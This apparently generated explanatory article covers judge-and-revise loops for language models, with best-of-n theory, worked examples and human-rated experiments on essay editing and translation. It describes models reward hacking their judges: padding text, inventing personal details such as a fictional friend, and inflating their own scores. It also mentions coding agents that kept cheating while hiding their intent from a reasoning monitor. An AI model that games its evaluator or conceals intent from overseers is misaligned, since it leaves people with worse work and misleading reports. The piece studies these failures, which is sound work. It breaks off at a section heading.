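# Evaluation reactivity: how a language model's outputs change when a judge model repeatedly scores them

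## How a judge-and-revise loop works and what can change in it

Evaluation reactivity is the change in a language model's outputs that results from evaluating them and feeding the result back. It arises in a common two-model setup in which a generator writes a text, a judge scores and criticises it, and the generator revises it. This cycle often repeats several times before any person reads the text. Developers build such loops because human review is slow and expensive. A judge's score can rise for several reasons, only some of which involve a better text, so it is hard to establish what the revisions do to the text.

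The judge-and-revise loop is older than its current names. Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, showed that models can evaluate outputs against written principles. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, treats that work as the basis for *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which a single model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. Agent frameworks, which are toolkits for chaining model calls together, then adopted the loop. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) gave a recipe that uses one model call for writing and another for evaluation, and Tzolov's *LLM Response Evaluation with Spring AI* (2025) provided a version for Java programmers. By 2026 the loop was a product feature. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the current documentation for the company's managed agents, describes a system in which the developer sends a task description and a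 list of criteria, and the platform supplies the judge and runs the rounds. Research has partly moved towards tying critiques to an outside signal, such as running the code or retrieving a source. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), reports that almost every new system in its corpus does this.

### One loop, step by step

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) built a loop for editing college application essays that is simple enough to follow in full. The task is to improve an essay against a rubric, a written list of criteria with a scale for each. Theirs has four criteria (conventions, depth, details and style), each scored from 1 to 10, plus an overall score and examples of high- and low-scoring essays. The starting text, called round 0, is an essay by a human applicant, though most loops start with the generator's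 own first attempt.

The judge now receives the rubric and the essay and produces a report listing strengths and weaknesses, suggestions and scores. A short program puts that report into the generator's prompt, along with the essay and an instruction to edit it. The generator then writes a new version of the essay. This ends round 1, and the new version becomes the judge's next input. Pan and colleagues stopped after five rounds regardless of the scores, which left six versions of each essay. The same model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both judge and generator, with different instructions for each role.

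In symbols, with *x* for the task, *y*ₜ for the draft after *t* revisions, *r*ₜ for the report on it and *h*ₜ for whatever earlier drafts and reports remain in the prompt:

*r*ₜ = Judge(*x*, *y*ₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = Generator(*x*, *y*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *h*ₜ)

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar notation, but with a deterministic checking program in place of the judge. The loop involves no training, so the models' weights stay fixed and only the text in their prompts changes from round to round. The generator also samples its words at random, to a degree the developer sets, so the same prompt can yield different drafts.

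### Where designs differ

Loops that go by the same name can differ at nearly every point of this circuit.

| Loop | Who judges | What the generator sees when it revises | When it stops | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | The same model under another prompt | Written feedback, with all earlier drafts and feedback | A stop signal in the feedback, or four rounds at most | The last draft |
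| Pan and colleagues | The same model under another prompt | Written feedback and scores, with one or three past rounds | After five rounds | Every version, for study |
| Tzolov | A different model | The question and the latest written feedback, without the old answer or its score | A rating that reaches the threshold, or the retry limit | The last answer, even if it failed |
| Anthropic | A grader in its own context window | An explanation of which criteria passed or failed | All criteria met, or the round limit (3 by default, 20 at most) | The agent's files as they stand |

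The form of the judge's report determines how much information the generator has to work with. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) distinguishes scores, which may be a pass or fail or a number on a scale, from non-score feedback such as a written assessment. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) calculate in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a rating on a five-point scale carries at most about 2.3 bits of information. Such a rating can show that a draft falls short, but almost nothing about where. Madaan and colleagues therefore prompted for feedback that names a concrete action and the exact phrases to change. The two forms also require different abilities from the judge. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates discrimination, or ranking good solutions above bad ones, from critiquing, or giving advice that leads to a better solution.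 A loop that returns only scores doesn't use the judge's critiquing ability.

Using one model to both write and judge is convenient, but the model may fail to notice the same errors when judging that it fails to avoid when writing. Tzolov assigns the judging to a separate model for this reason. Anthropic's design separates the roles differently, by giving the grader a fresh context window. This keeps the agent's earlier choices out of the grader's input, but does not by itself change which errors the grader tends to miss.

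Judges also differ in what they can see. Kumar and colleagues call a judge informed when it has the material that the output must respect, such as the user's instruction or a source document, and blind when it lacks that material. A judge may also see earlier versions of the output. In the essay loop, the judge that steered the edits, called the in-loop judge, had earlier versions in its prompt. A second copy, called the outside judge, scored each essay on its own and gave no feedback. The two can give the same essay different scores.

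The stopping rule determines how much revision happens. If the judge can end the loop by approving a draft, there may be no revision to study. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that a judge with this power accepted the first draft on most questions. The loop can instead run for a fixed number of rounds, or, as in one variant in that study, the judge can be required to reject drafts until at least two revisions exist.

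The remaining choice is which version to return. Many loops return the last one. Others return the one with the highest score, which makes them a form of best-of-*n*, which means generating *n* candidates, having the judge score them all, and keeping the top one. Best-of-*n* doesn't require revision or feedback, since the candidates can be *n* independent first attempts.

### What "reactivity" means here

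The term "reactivity" comes from the study of people. Psychologists use it for how people change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them, and experimenters try to design studies that avoid it. Sociologists study it in its own right, usually starting from Espeland and Sauder's 2007 article on media rankings of law schools, *Rankings and Reactivity*. Espeland and Sauder argue that public measures change the institutions they measure because people respond to being evaluated. The two mechanisms they identify are the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the expectations a measure creates help make it true, and commensuration, which converts unlike qualities into a common number.

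Part of this applies to language models. A rubric with an overall score is a small example of commensuration because it puts an essay's grammar and originality on one scale, and a revision can then trade one for the other. Language models also fit the broader point that a measurement stops being neutral once its result goes back to the thing measured.

A dean who sees a school fall in the rankings may worry, and may move money from teaching to whatever the ranking counts. That psychology does not carry over to a generator, whose text changes because its prompt changes. Calling this reactivity does not imply that the model has a motive or is aware of being evaluated. Silent observation can also be enough to change what a person does, whereas a judge that scores drafts and sends nothing back has no effect on what the generator writes next. Evaluation reactivity is also distinct from evaluation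 awareness, the term in AI safety for a model's capacity to tell a test from real use.

Reactivity covers both helpful and harmful changes. A generator reacts to evaluation when it fixes a wrong date because the judge's report pointed it out, and also when it pads an essay because the judge rewards length. Drift is the buildup, over several rounds, of changes in style or content that nobody asked for.

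### Three effects and one subtraction

Suppose the judge gives a draft 6 out of 10 at round 0 and 8 at round 3. Revision alone may have raised the score, because a second pass may smooth the text, lengthen it or correct an error, whatever the judge's report said. The content of the report may also have led the generator to make changes it would not otherwise have made. Selection is a third possible cause. Drafts vary by chance, so a loop that keeps the high-scoring ones will return higher scores even if the feedback influenced none of them.

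The demonstration that comes with Tzolov's guide shows how easily selection can be mistaken for the effect of feedback. A user asks for the weather in Paris, and the generator calls a deliberately faulty tool that returns −125, 15 or −255 degrees at random. In the sample run, the tool first returns −255. The judge fails the answer, explaining that such a temperature is physically impossible, and the generator tries again. This time the tool returns 15 and the judge passes the answer. The feedback could not have caused this change, because it has no effect on the tool's random draw. The demonstration allows 16 attempts, so a loop with no written feedback would reach 15 degrees about 99.8% of the time, provided the judge rejects the other two values. Stopping at the first answer that passes is a form of selection. The accepted answer is more plausible than the rejected ones but no better founded,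 since all three temperatures come from the same random draw.

Separating the causes takes a comparison run. In a no-report control, the generator starts from the same round-0 draft and goes through the same number of rounds, but its prompt tells it only to revise. The report's own effect is then:

report's effect = (change under the loop) − (change under the no-report control)

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, define "critique gain" as the result of a pipeline with a critic minus the result of the same pipeline without one. The earlier *Self-Refine* paper contains the numbers for this subtraction. In its code-optimisation task, ChatGPT wrote, criticised and revised programs, and an automatic metric measured the share it had optimised. That share rose from 23.9% to 27.5% with specific feedback and to 24.8% without feedback.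 Revising therefore accounted for 0.9 points of the 3.6-point gain, and the feedback for the other 2.7. Differences this small need error bars before anyone relies on them, but the subtraction is the right method. Kumar and colleagues note that studies of self-correction rarely include a control of this kind.

The subtraction works only if both runs select their output the same way, either by returning the last version or by choosing the best of the same number of candidates. In *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, Aguilar Martín (2026) traced one apparent gain from score-only feedback to choosing the best of 12 candidates. Stopping rules can also make the runs differ. In Kumar and colleagues' loop, a draft is not revised if the judge finds no defect, while the control is simply told to revise. The effect they measured therefore includes any benefit or harm from leaving a draft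 alone.

A feedback report adds length and structure to a prompt as well as information, so some researchers use a placebo report that can hold length and structure constant. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compares real feedback with a version that keeps the format and the coarse signs of progress but scrambles the details, which isolates the effect of the details. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) also calls for an equal number of attempts in each condition. A loop that produces five drafts should be compared with five fresh attempts made without feedback, because a draft can improve on the previous one without being better than a fresh attempt.

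A rising judge score is not enough to tell whether revising, the report or selection caused the rise, because all three affect it. The score may also vary when the text stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same pairs of answers twice under identical settings, and the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. A loop that stops at the first passing score can therefore stop because of chance variation in the judge's scoring.

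The score may also rise through reward hacking, which means raising it by exploiting the judge's errors while the true quality stays level or falls. The term comes from training, where an optimiser adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward. Pan and colleagues point out that the same condition arises in a revision loop, where the weights do not change, because the loop also optimises against an imperfect stand-in for what people want. A no-report control does not rule out reward hacking. If the judge's score rises more under the loop than under the control, the report caused the extra rise, but the text may still be worse. Checking this requires an independent measure that the loop neither sees nor optimises, such as ratings by people who do not know which version they are reading. Kumar and colleagues left the final scoring to a program because, if the judge that guides the revisions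 and the judge that grades them make similar mistakes, those mistakes count as improvement.

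## What theory predicts when a judge's score becomes the target

Most of the mathematics on imperfect scores concerns best-of-*n* and training, because a revision loop is harder to formalize. The results are still relevant to revision loops because they show which of a judge's errors cause damage and why its scores can keep rising after the texts have started to get worse.

### True quality, judge score and the gap

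Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be the true quality of output *y* on task *x*, and *R̂*(*x*, *y*) the score the judge gives it. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each possible output. A generator with a fixed prompt is a policy, and so is the same generator followed by a step that keeps the best of eight drafts. Each policy has two averages and a difference between them:

*J*(π) = the mean of *R* over the outputs of π

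*Ĵ*(π) = the mean of *R̂* over the same outputs

*g* = *R̂* − *R* for a single output, and *Ĵ*(π) − *J*(π) for a policy

The notation follows *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026). *R* is an idealisation, so experiments use an independent measure in its place, which has its own errors. The gap *g* makes sense only when both scores are on the same scale, and Wahi advises reporting *J* and *Ĵ* as well. The gap can widen even while the text improves, if the score rises faster.

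Adding the same amount to every score, so that *R̂* = *R* + *c*, does not affect which draft best-of-*n* selects, because the method uses only the order of the scores. A judge that scores every draft two points too high therefore picks the same draft as a perfect judge, and the gap between its score and the true score stays at 2 however many drafts it compares. The error can also differ between tasks, provided it is the same for all drafts of a given task. In a loop with a pass mark, however, a constant error can matter, because a judge that scores too high will pass drafts that needed another round.

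A judge's errors cause harm only if they rank a worse text above a better one and the generator can produce the worse text. If a judge would give full marks to a page of flattery but the generator never writes one, that error causes no loss in best-of-*n*.

### A worked example: the padded text

Suppose a generator writes one of three kinds of text:

| Text | Probability | True score *R* | Judge's score *R̂* |
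|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| Better | 0.15 | 7 | 7 |
| Padded | 0.05 | 4 | 8 |

The judge makes one mistake, on one draft in twenty. To see how this mistake affects best-of-*n*, we need the probability of returning each text. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula. If *F* is the probability that a single draft scores no higher than a given text, and *F*⁻ is the probability that it scores strictly lower, best-of-*n* returns that text with probability *F*ⁿ − (*F*⁻)ⁿ.

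Here the formula has a simple reading. Best-of-*n* returns an ordinary text only if all *n* drafts are ordinary, which has probability 0.80ⁿ. It returns a padded text whenever the pool contains at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. In the remaining cases, with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.80ⁿ, it returns the better text. Multiplying by the scores and collecting terms gives:

*Ĵ*(*n*) = 8 − 0.95ⁿ − 2 × 0.80ⁿ

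*J*(*n*) = 4 + 3 × 0.95ⁿ − 2 × 0.80ⁿ

| *n* | Chance of returning the better text | Chance of returning the padded text | Mean judge score | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 5.45 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 6.37 | 5.62 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 7.00 | 5.65 |
| 32 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 7.80 | 4.58 |

The judge's mean score keeps rising as *n* grows. The true mean peaks at 5.68 when *n* is 6, and with 17 or more drafts it is lower than for a single unselected draft. The mean gap between the two scores is 4 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), which is the four-point error times the chance that at least one of the *n* drafts is padded.

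The turn comes from what one more draft can change. Going from *n* to *n* + 1 drafts alters the true mean by

*J*(*n* + 1) − *J*(*n*) = 0.40 × 0.80ⁿ − 0.15 × 0.95ⁿ

When the pool has few drafts, the current winner is often ordinary, and a new draft has a fair chance of improving on it. Once the pool almost always holds a better text, a new draft can change the result only if it is padded, which makes the result worse. The expected gain from a better draft shrinks faster than the expected loss from a padded one, and after *n* = 6 the loss is larger. The fault lies in how the judge scores padded texts, since a judge that scored them correctly would get a true mean of 6.99 from the same 32 drafts.

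Picking the draft with the highest score favours drafts the judge has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's worth.

A judge's high average accuracy does not prevent over-optimisation. The judge in the example is exactly right on 95% of drafts, but selection concentrates on the other 5%. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They measure a judge by its mean squared error over the generator's ordinary output (0.8 in the example) and show that best-of-*n* can still over-optimise once *n* passes a threshold. Their analysis also depends on coverage, meaning how readily the generator produces the good answers. They define coverage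 as the average of π\*(*y*)/π(*y*) over the outputs of π\*, the target policy one would like to match. If the target policy always returns the better text, this average is 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and it rises as good answers become rarer. They also prove a limit on every selection method. For any coverage value *C* of at least 16 that the generator allows, and a mean squared error ε², there are cases in which the method falls short of the target by at least a quarter of √(*C*ε²).

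Better selection rules can remove the decline. Huang and colleagues propose one whose guarantee does not worsen as *n* grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that plain best-of-*n* is already optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons won, if *n* is well chosen. It also gives a regularised version that does not get worse with more drafts. Both rules keep the selected output closer to what the generator would ordinarily write, which helps when the overrated texts are rare, as they are here.

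### Four possible curves

Khalaf and colleagues describe four regimes, of which gain followed by loss is only one, and link them to how true quality changes at the bottom and at the top of the judge's ranking. The padded-text example can produce all four. The table below changes only the true scores, keeping the three probabilities at 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and the judge's order the same.

| Regime | True scores, from the judge's lowest-ranked text to its highest | Mean true score at *n* = 1, 4, 8, 32 |
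|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | 5, 7, 8 | 5.45, 6.37, 7.00, 7.80 |
| Gain, then loss | 5, 7, 4 | 5.25, 5.62, 5.65, 4.58 |
| Immediate loss | 7, 5, 4 | 6.55, 5.63, 5.00, 4.20 |
| Loss, then gain | 5, 3, 7 | 4.80, 4.56, 4.68, 6.23 |

Khalaf and colleagues call the last regime "reward grokking". It arises when the judge overrates a certain kind of middling text but scores the very best text correctly, so quality falls when the judge selects from a small pool of outputs and recovers when the pool is large.

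Their theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows steady gain as one of the outcomes. According to the theorem, any bounded measure of true quality either moves in one direction as *n* grows or turns exactly once. This claim seems too broad. For example, a model might produce four texts with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.099 and 0.001, which the judge ranks in that order from worst to best and whose true scores are 5, 7, 3 and 8. The mean true score rises from about 5.6 at *n* = 1 to 5.75 at *n* = 2, falls to 3.26 at *n* = 40 and is back up to 6.16 by *n* = 1,000. The curve can turn as often as true quality changes direction along the judge's ranking, and the four regimes cover the cases with at most one such change.

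A second line of theory concerns extreme scores. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the law depends on the tail of the measure's error, meaning how often very large errors occur. It distinguishes a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on true quality.

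In the benign case, quality and error both follow bell curves, and quality varies more than error. Selecting for ever higher scores then keeps raising true quality, even though the score becomes almost useless for telling the selected outputs apart. If quality has variance 4 and an independent error has variance 1, each extra point of score at the high end brings about 0.8 points of quality. In the strong case, very large errors are fairly common and fall mainly on poor outputs, so selecting for high scores drives true quality towards its minimum. These theorems assume that scores can grow without limit, but a ten-point judge's scores cannot. The corresponding measure for such a judge is the share of top-scored texts that received their scores by mistake, which is all of them in the padded-text example.

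### Distance from the base model

Developers often try to contain reward hacking by limiting how far optimisation moves a model from its starting behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become and averages it over the outputs of the new policy. Zero means no change, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-*n*, Beirami and colleagues prove that

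KL ≤ log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The bound is about 1.20 nats at *n* = 8 and 2.50 at *n* = 32. Beirami and colleagues refute earlier papers that treated it as the exact distance. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the distance can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. In the padded-text example, the distance at *n* = 8 is 0.97 nats. The formula is nearly exact when each output is very improbable, which is true of long texts, and no two outputs have the same score.

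Wahi shows that limiting the distance from the base model also limits how much the mean gap can change. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width *M*, the gap changes by at most *M* × √(KL/2). The errors in the example run from 0 to 4, so at *n* = 8 the gap can grow by at most about 3.1 points, and it actually grows by 1.15. The guarantee is loose, and it covers only the gap, so the text may still get worse.

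Distance also doesn't show which of two methods is more exposed to a judge's errors, because the direction of the change can matter far more. Wahi's counterexample has three equally likely outputs, all of true quality 0, and a judge that wrongly gives the second a score of 1. One policy moves most of the probability to the first output, at a distance of 0.280 nats, and the mean gap between score and true quality falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another policy moves a little probability to the second output, at a distance of only 0.013 nats, and the gap rises to 0.40.

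Wahi applies this to three ways of optimising against a score. Training changes a model's weights and can shift its behaviour on every input. Selection, such as best-of-*n*, leaves the generator unchanged and can return only outputs it has already produced. Revising a stored prompt changes the instructions for all later inputs. Anyone can read the new prompt, but a one-line edit may alter behaviour more than a long one, so limiting edits does not limit how far behaviour can shift.

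A small calculation with five outputs compares selection, training and prompting. It uses exact probabilities and mathematical stand-ins for training and prompting, not a language model. Mean true quality starts at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the judge overrates two rare outputs, selection raises true quality to about 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. The stand-in for training peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40, while the restricted prompt ends at 0.60 because it cannot concentrate on the rarest output. When the judge overrates the most common output, the restriction does not help, and true quality under the prompt falls to 0.04. Wahi concludes that none of the three is safest in general, because the risk depends on which outputs the judge misjudges and which outputs the method can reach.

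A judge-and-revise loop that returns its highest-scoring version combines prompting with selection. The bound on best-of-*n* is then measured relative to the prompted generator, whose outputs may already have shifted. Suppose a comment such as "develop this further" raises the chance of a padded draft from 0.05 to 0.20 and lowers the chance of an ordinary one by the same amount. The chance that the highest-scoring of four independent drafts is padded then rises from 19% to 59%, and the mean true score of the selected draft falls from 5.62 to 4.87.

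### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis and repaired judges

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer a general account of why such errors exist and why optimisation finds them. Their Proxy Compression Hypothesis names three forces:

- Compression. A judge turns many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may look equally good.
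- Amplification. Optimisation pushes towards outputs that score well without being good, because they are often cheaper to produce than good ones.
- Co-adaptation. The model and its evaluator change in response to each other, and this can stabilise the blind spots they share.

(Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap with the opposite sign, as true quality minus score.) In the padded-text example, compression is the judge's failure to distinguish development from padding, and amplification comes from a larger *n*. Wahi's production report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), similarly concludes from practice that when a learnable signal is easier to satisfy than the real goal, a model tends to satisfy the signal instead.

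The hypothesis is more useful for sorting cases than for making predictions. Wang and colleagues say that optimising under such compression inevitably leads to reward hacking, but Wahi objects that compression alone does not imply hacking. A single number can preserve exactly the ranking that a task needs, and optimising it then does no damage.

Co-adaptation also applies to fewer cases than it may seem to, because the judge stays fixed in most revision loops. Wahi distinguishes these loops from cases where someone repairs the judge after finding an exploit and optimisation then resumes against the new version. A fixed judge's errors are present from the start, but how soon the loop will produce texts that exploit them is an open question. A repair changes how the judge ranks texts, but other errors may remain. For example, after a developer corrects the score for padding, the judge may still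 overrate a text with an invented source. If one draft in a hundred has this flaw, at least one such draft would appear in 8% of pools of eight drafts and 28% of pools of 32.

Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and others in which a second model monitored the written reasoning of coding agents for signs of cheating. The monitor worked well until training began to reward the agents for passing it. Some agents then kept cheating but left their intent out of their reasoning.

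Retraining the scorer can also help. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained a scorer four times on the latest outputs of the model it was scoring. That model was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the scorers were smaller Pythia models, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters as the measure of true quality. Over-optimisation shrank with each retraining, and it shrank most when the scorer's training data included every earlier round. A small amount remained after four iterations under every design, and for most methods the gains diminished after three. These results come from training rather than a revision loop.

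### What carries over to revision loops

Best-of-*n* theory assumes independent drafts, but each revision starts from the one before. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) states this difference formally. Results for *n* = 5 therefore do not apply to five rounds of revision. The fifth draft may retain padding from the first, or lie further from the base model than any bound for five independent drafts allows. KL distances do not simply add up, so a bound on each round does not give a bound on the whole loop.

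Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model the sequential case directly, for answers that are either right or wrong. Let *a* be the chance that a revision keeps a right answer right, and *b* the chance that it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy after round *t* is then

Acc*ₜ* = *a* × Acc*ₜ*₋₁ + *b* × (1 − Acc*ₜ*₋₁)

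and it converges to *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*) wherever it starts. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3 the limit is 75%. A model that begins at 50% climbs to 60% and then 66%, while one that begins at 90% falls to 84% after a single round. Revision can thus lower quality without any reward hacking, simply because it breaks some answers that were already right.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared the formula with five rounds of self-correction by eight models on eight datasets, and the predicted curves closely fit the results. Each model revised its answers after being asked the question again, without a judge's report, and the researchers measured accuracy with the datasets' tests and answer keys. The theory also assumes that the model sees only its latest answer, which is false if the loop keeps old drafts and reports in the prompt. It further assumes that *a* and *b* stay constant, which is false if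 the reports become more helpful or more misleading from round to round.

None of these theories predicts how large a judge's errors will be. In the padded-text example, raising the padded text's true score from 4 to 6 moves the best *n* from 6 to 13, and the true mean then never falls below that of a single draft. Khalaf and colleagues have an algorithm that finds where selection should stop, but it needs a set of outputs with both true scores and judge scores. The drafts the judge ranks highest are most in need of an independent score, but an ordinary sample of the generator's output may include very few of them.

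## Experiments in which people rated each revision

For most kinds of writing, an independent score has to come from people, since a program cannot check whether an essay or a page of advice is good. Rating every round by hand is slow and expensive, so few researchers have done it. Two of the main experiments date from 2024 and used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The figures are out of date, but the experiments still show how a judge's scores can diverge from human ratings during a loop. A third experiment followed a 2025 model through ten revisions, and studies from 2026 add ratings by professionals for newer models.

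### Application essays

Pan and colleagues designed their essay loop for this comparison. They started with 23 application essays from a 2019 collection, too early for a language model to have helped write them. They ran each essay through the five-round loop in four settings, one for each combination of the generator and the judge having one or three past rounds in its prompt. This produced 92 sequences with GPT-3.5 in both roles and another 92 with GPT-4 in both.

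Pan and colleagues hired 23 freelance annotators to score the essays and gave them the same rubric as the models. All were native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three annotators rated each essay. No annotator saw two versions from the same sequence, so none could give a draft credit just for improving on the last one. The outside judge also saw one essay at a time.

With GPT-3.5, the in-loop judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. Over the later rounds, the in-loop judge's scores rose and levelled off, while the annotators' scores stayed well below them and fell in the final round. The outside judge's scores stayed close to the annotators'.

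The annotators' scores kept rising along with the in-loop judge's only for grammar and punctuation. Their scores for depth, details and style stopped improving after the first round or fell in the last few rounds. A plausible reason is that grammar has firmer rules, which leave a model and a human reader less room to disagree about what counts as an improvement.

One published GPT-3.5 sequence illustrates what the judge rewarded. The original essay is an applicant's story about leading a school choral speaking team, and it ends with an offhand joke about the team's success. The judge's feedback was to add deeper reflection. The second revision added two general sentences about how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership, and the judge raised its score for depth from 7 to 9. By the fourth revision, the joke was gone and the essay ended with a longer passage on the writer's "leadership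 philosophy". The judge kept giving such feedback because its instructions were to suggest improvements even to a good essay. Its scores were also inconsistent. It lowered the score for details from 9 to 7 on the third revision, which repeats the second word for word.

GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Its in-loop scores were again higher than the annotators', but the annotators' scores also rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though results from two models are only weak evidence for this.

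In the published GPT-4 sequence, the judge's feedback on an essay about happiness was to add personal examples. The generator invented a difficult college semester and then a lawyer friend called Lisa, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9 to 10. The rubric had no criterion for truth, and an annotator who saw only one version could not tell that these details were invented. The human scores in this experiment therefore measure how well an essay appears to meet the rubric, which is narrower than its quality as an application.

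### Ten rounds of translation

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate sentences into English, list the errors in their own translations and revise them. The source languages were Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, chosen because models still made many mistakes in them. Each minor error subtracted one point and each major error five, on a scale from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. The paper defines "self-bias" as the model's own score minus the true score, which is the proxy gap for a model that judges its own work.

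Most of the study used BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference, in place of human scores. To check the result, one graduate student who could see the reference translations marked the errors in 50 Yoruba examples from rounds 0 and 10 for each of three models.

| Generator and judge | Human score, round 0 and round 10 | Model's own score, round 0 and round 10 | Self-bias, round 0 and round 10 |
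|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0, −15.1 | −6.92, −0.52 | 8.06, 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −22.2, −21.9 | −2.61, −0.03 | 19.6, 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3, −18.3 | −8.92, −0.72 | 9.62, 17.6 |

(Gemini's two scores at round 0 differ by 8.38, which does not match the published 9.62, but the gap roughly doubles either way.)

After ten rounds, GPT-4's translations were as faulty as at the start, while GPT-4 scored them as almost perfect. The gap between a model's scores for its own translations and their quality grew least for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but only because its scores started too close to the maximum to rise much.

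One Yoruba sentence shows the process in miniature. According to the reference, a speaker has mice that are four months old and that used to have diabetes but no longer do. GPT-4's versions of the central phrase were:

| Round | GPT-4's translation | Human score | GPT-4's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| 1 | "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 |
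| 2 | "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 |

GPT-4 also changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", and described the speaker first as adding, then as clarifying, then as elaborating. It never corrected the animals' age or the direction of the change in their health. At round 2, it found nothing wrong, although both mistakes remained.

GPT-4 could fix the sentence when another model found the errors. In a second run, the feedback came from InstructScore, a separate model that could see the reference translation. It gave the location, type and severity of each error, but no corrections. Human raters scored the successive versions −11, −2 and −1, and the last version described the mice as four months old and formerly diabetic. This feedback was idealized, since a real translation task has no reference to consult. Still, the result suggests that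 GPT-4's weakness in the first run was more in judging the translation than in revising it.

The loop's acceptance rule explains part of the rise in the models' own scores. Xu and colleagues kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the version before, so a model's score could never fall, and a revision that the model happened to overrate was likely to survive. This winner's curse would widen the gap even if the written feedback did nothing. Xu and colleagues found a similar widening with selection alone. When LLaMA2-7B picked the best of 32 of its own Yoruba translations, its self-bias was 20.9, compared with 8.75 for a single translation.

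### Shared context and shared errors

Pan and colleagues offer two explanations for why the judge's scores diverge from human scores. The first is that the two models share a growing history of drafts and reports. As this history gets longer, the instruction that sets each model's role becomes a smaller part of its prompt, so the two prompts become more alike. Pan and colleagues suspect that this leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

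The four settings varied how many past rounds the GPT-3.5 generator and judge had in their prompts. When both had one round, or both had three, the judge's in-loop scores clearly diverged from the annotators' scores. When one had three rounds and the other had one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of text in the prompts cannot explain this, because the mismatched pairs had four rounds in total, while the pair with one round each had only two. When both had the same number of rounds, the gap was larger with three than with one.

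This result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a system around it. With 23 essays per setting, a gap that is not statistically significant may still be real. A judge given three past rounds also had access to its earlier advice in the mismatched setting, so the result is not well explained by judges scoring drafts higher for following their advice.

The second explanation is that the generator and the judge share errors because they are the same model. When the generator wrongly treats a change as an improvement, the judge is likely to score it as one too, so the loop moves towards texts that exploit their common weakness. Pan and colleagues did not test this, since they never paired two different models. Their outside judge is evidence that shared error cannot explain all of the inflation. It was the same model with the same weaknesses, yet its scores stayed near the annotators',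 so something in the in-loop judge's prompt must have contributed.

A paraphrasing test by Xu and colleagues supports shared error more directly. They took 100 English translations from a separate translation system and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini to reword them in their own style, without trying to improve them. The rewording lowered the translations' BLEURT scores, but each model's own scores rose relative to BLEURT's. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the translations before the rewording. The test had no loop and no history, so the models' bias toward their own phrasing is enough to produce some inflation.

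The translation loop also shows that limiting a judge's context does not by itself keep its scores close to human ratings. Each call saw only the latest translation or feedback, so the judge had about as little history as Pan and colleagues' outside judge, but its scores still moved far from the human ones. The difference between the two results may come from the translation loop's acceptance rule, which used the judge's score to decide which versions to keep. It may also come from the task, because GPT-4 overrated its Yoruba translations by eight points before revising any of them.

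### Ten revisions without a judge

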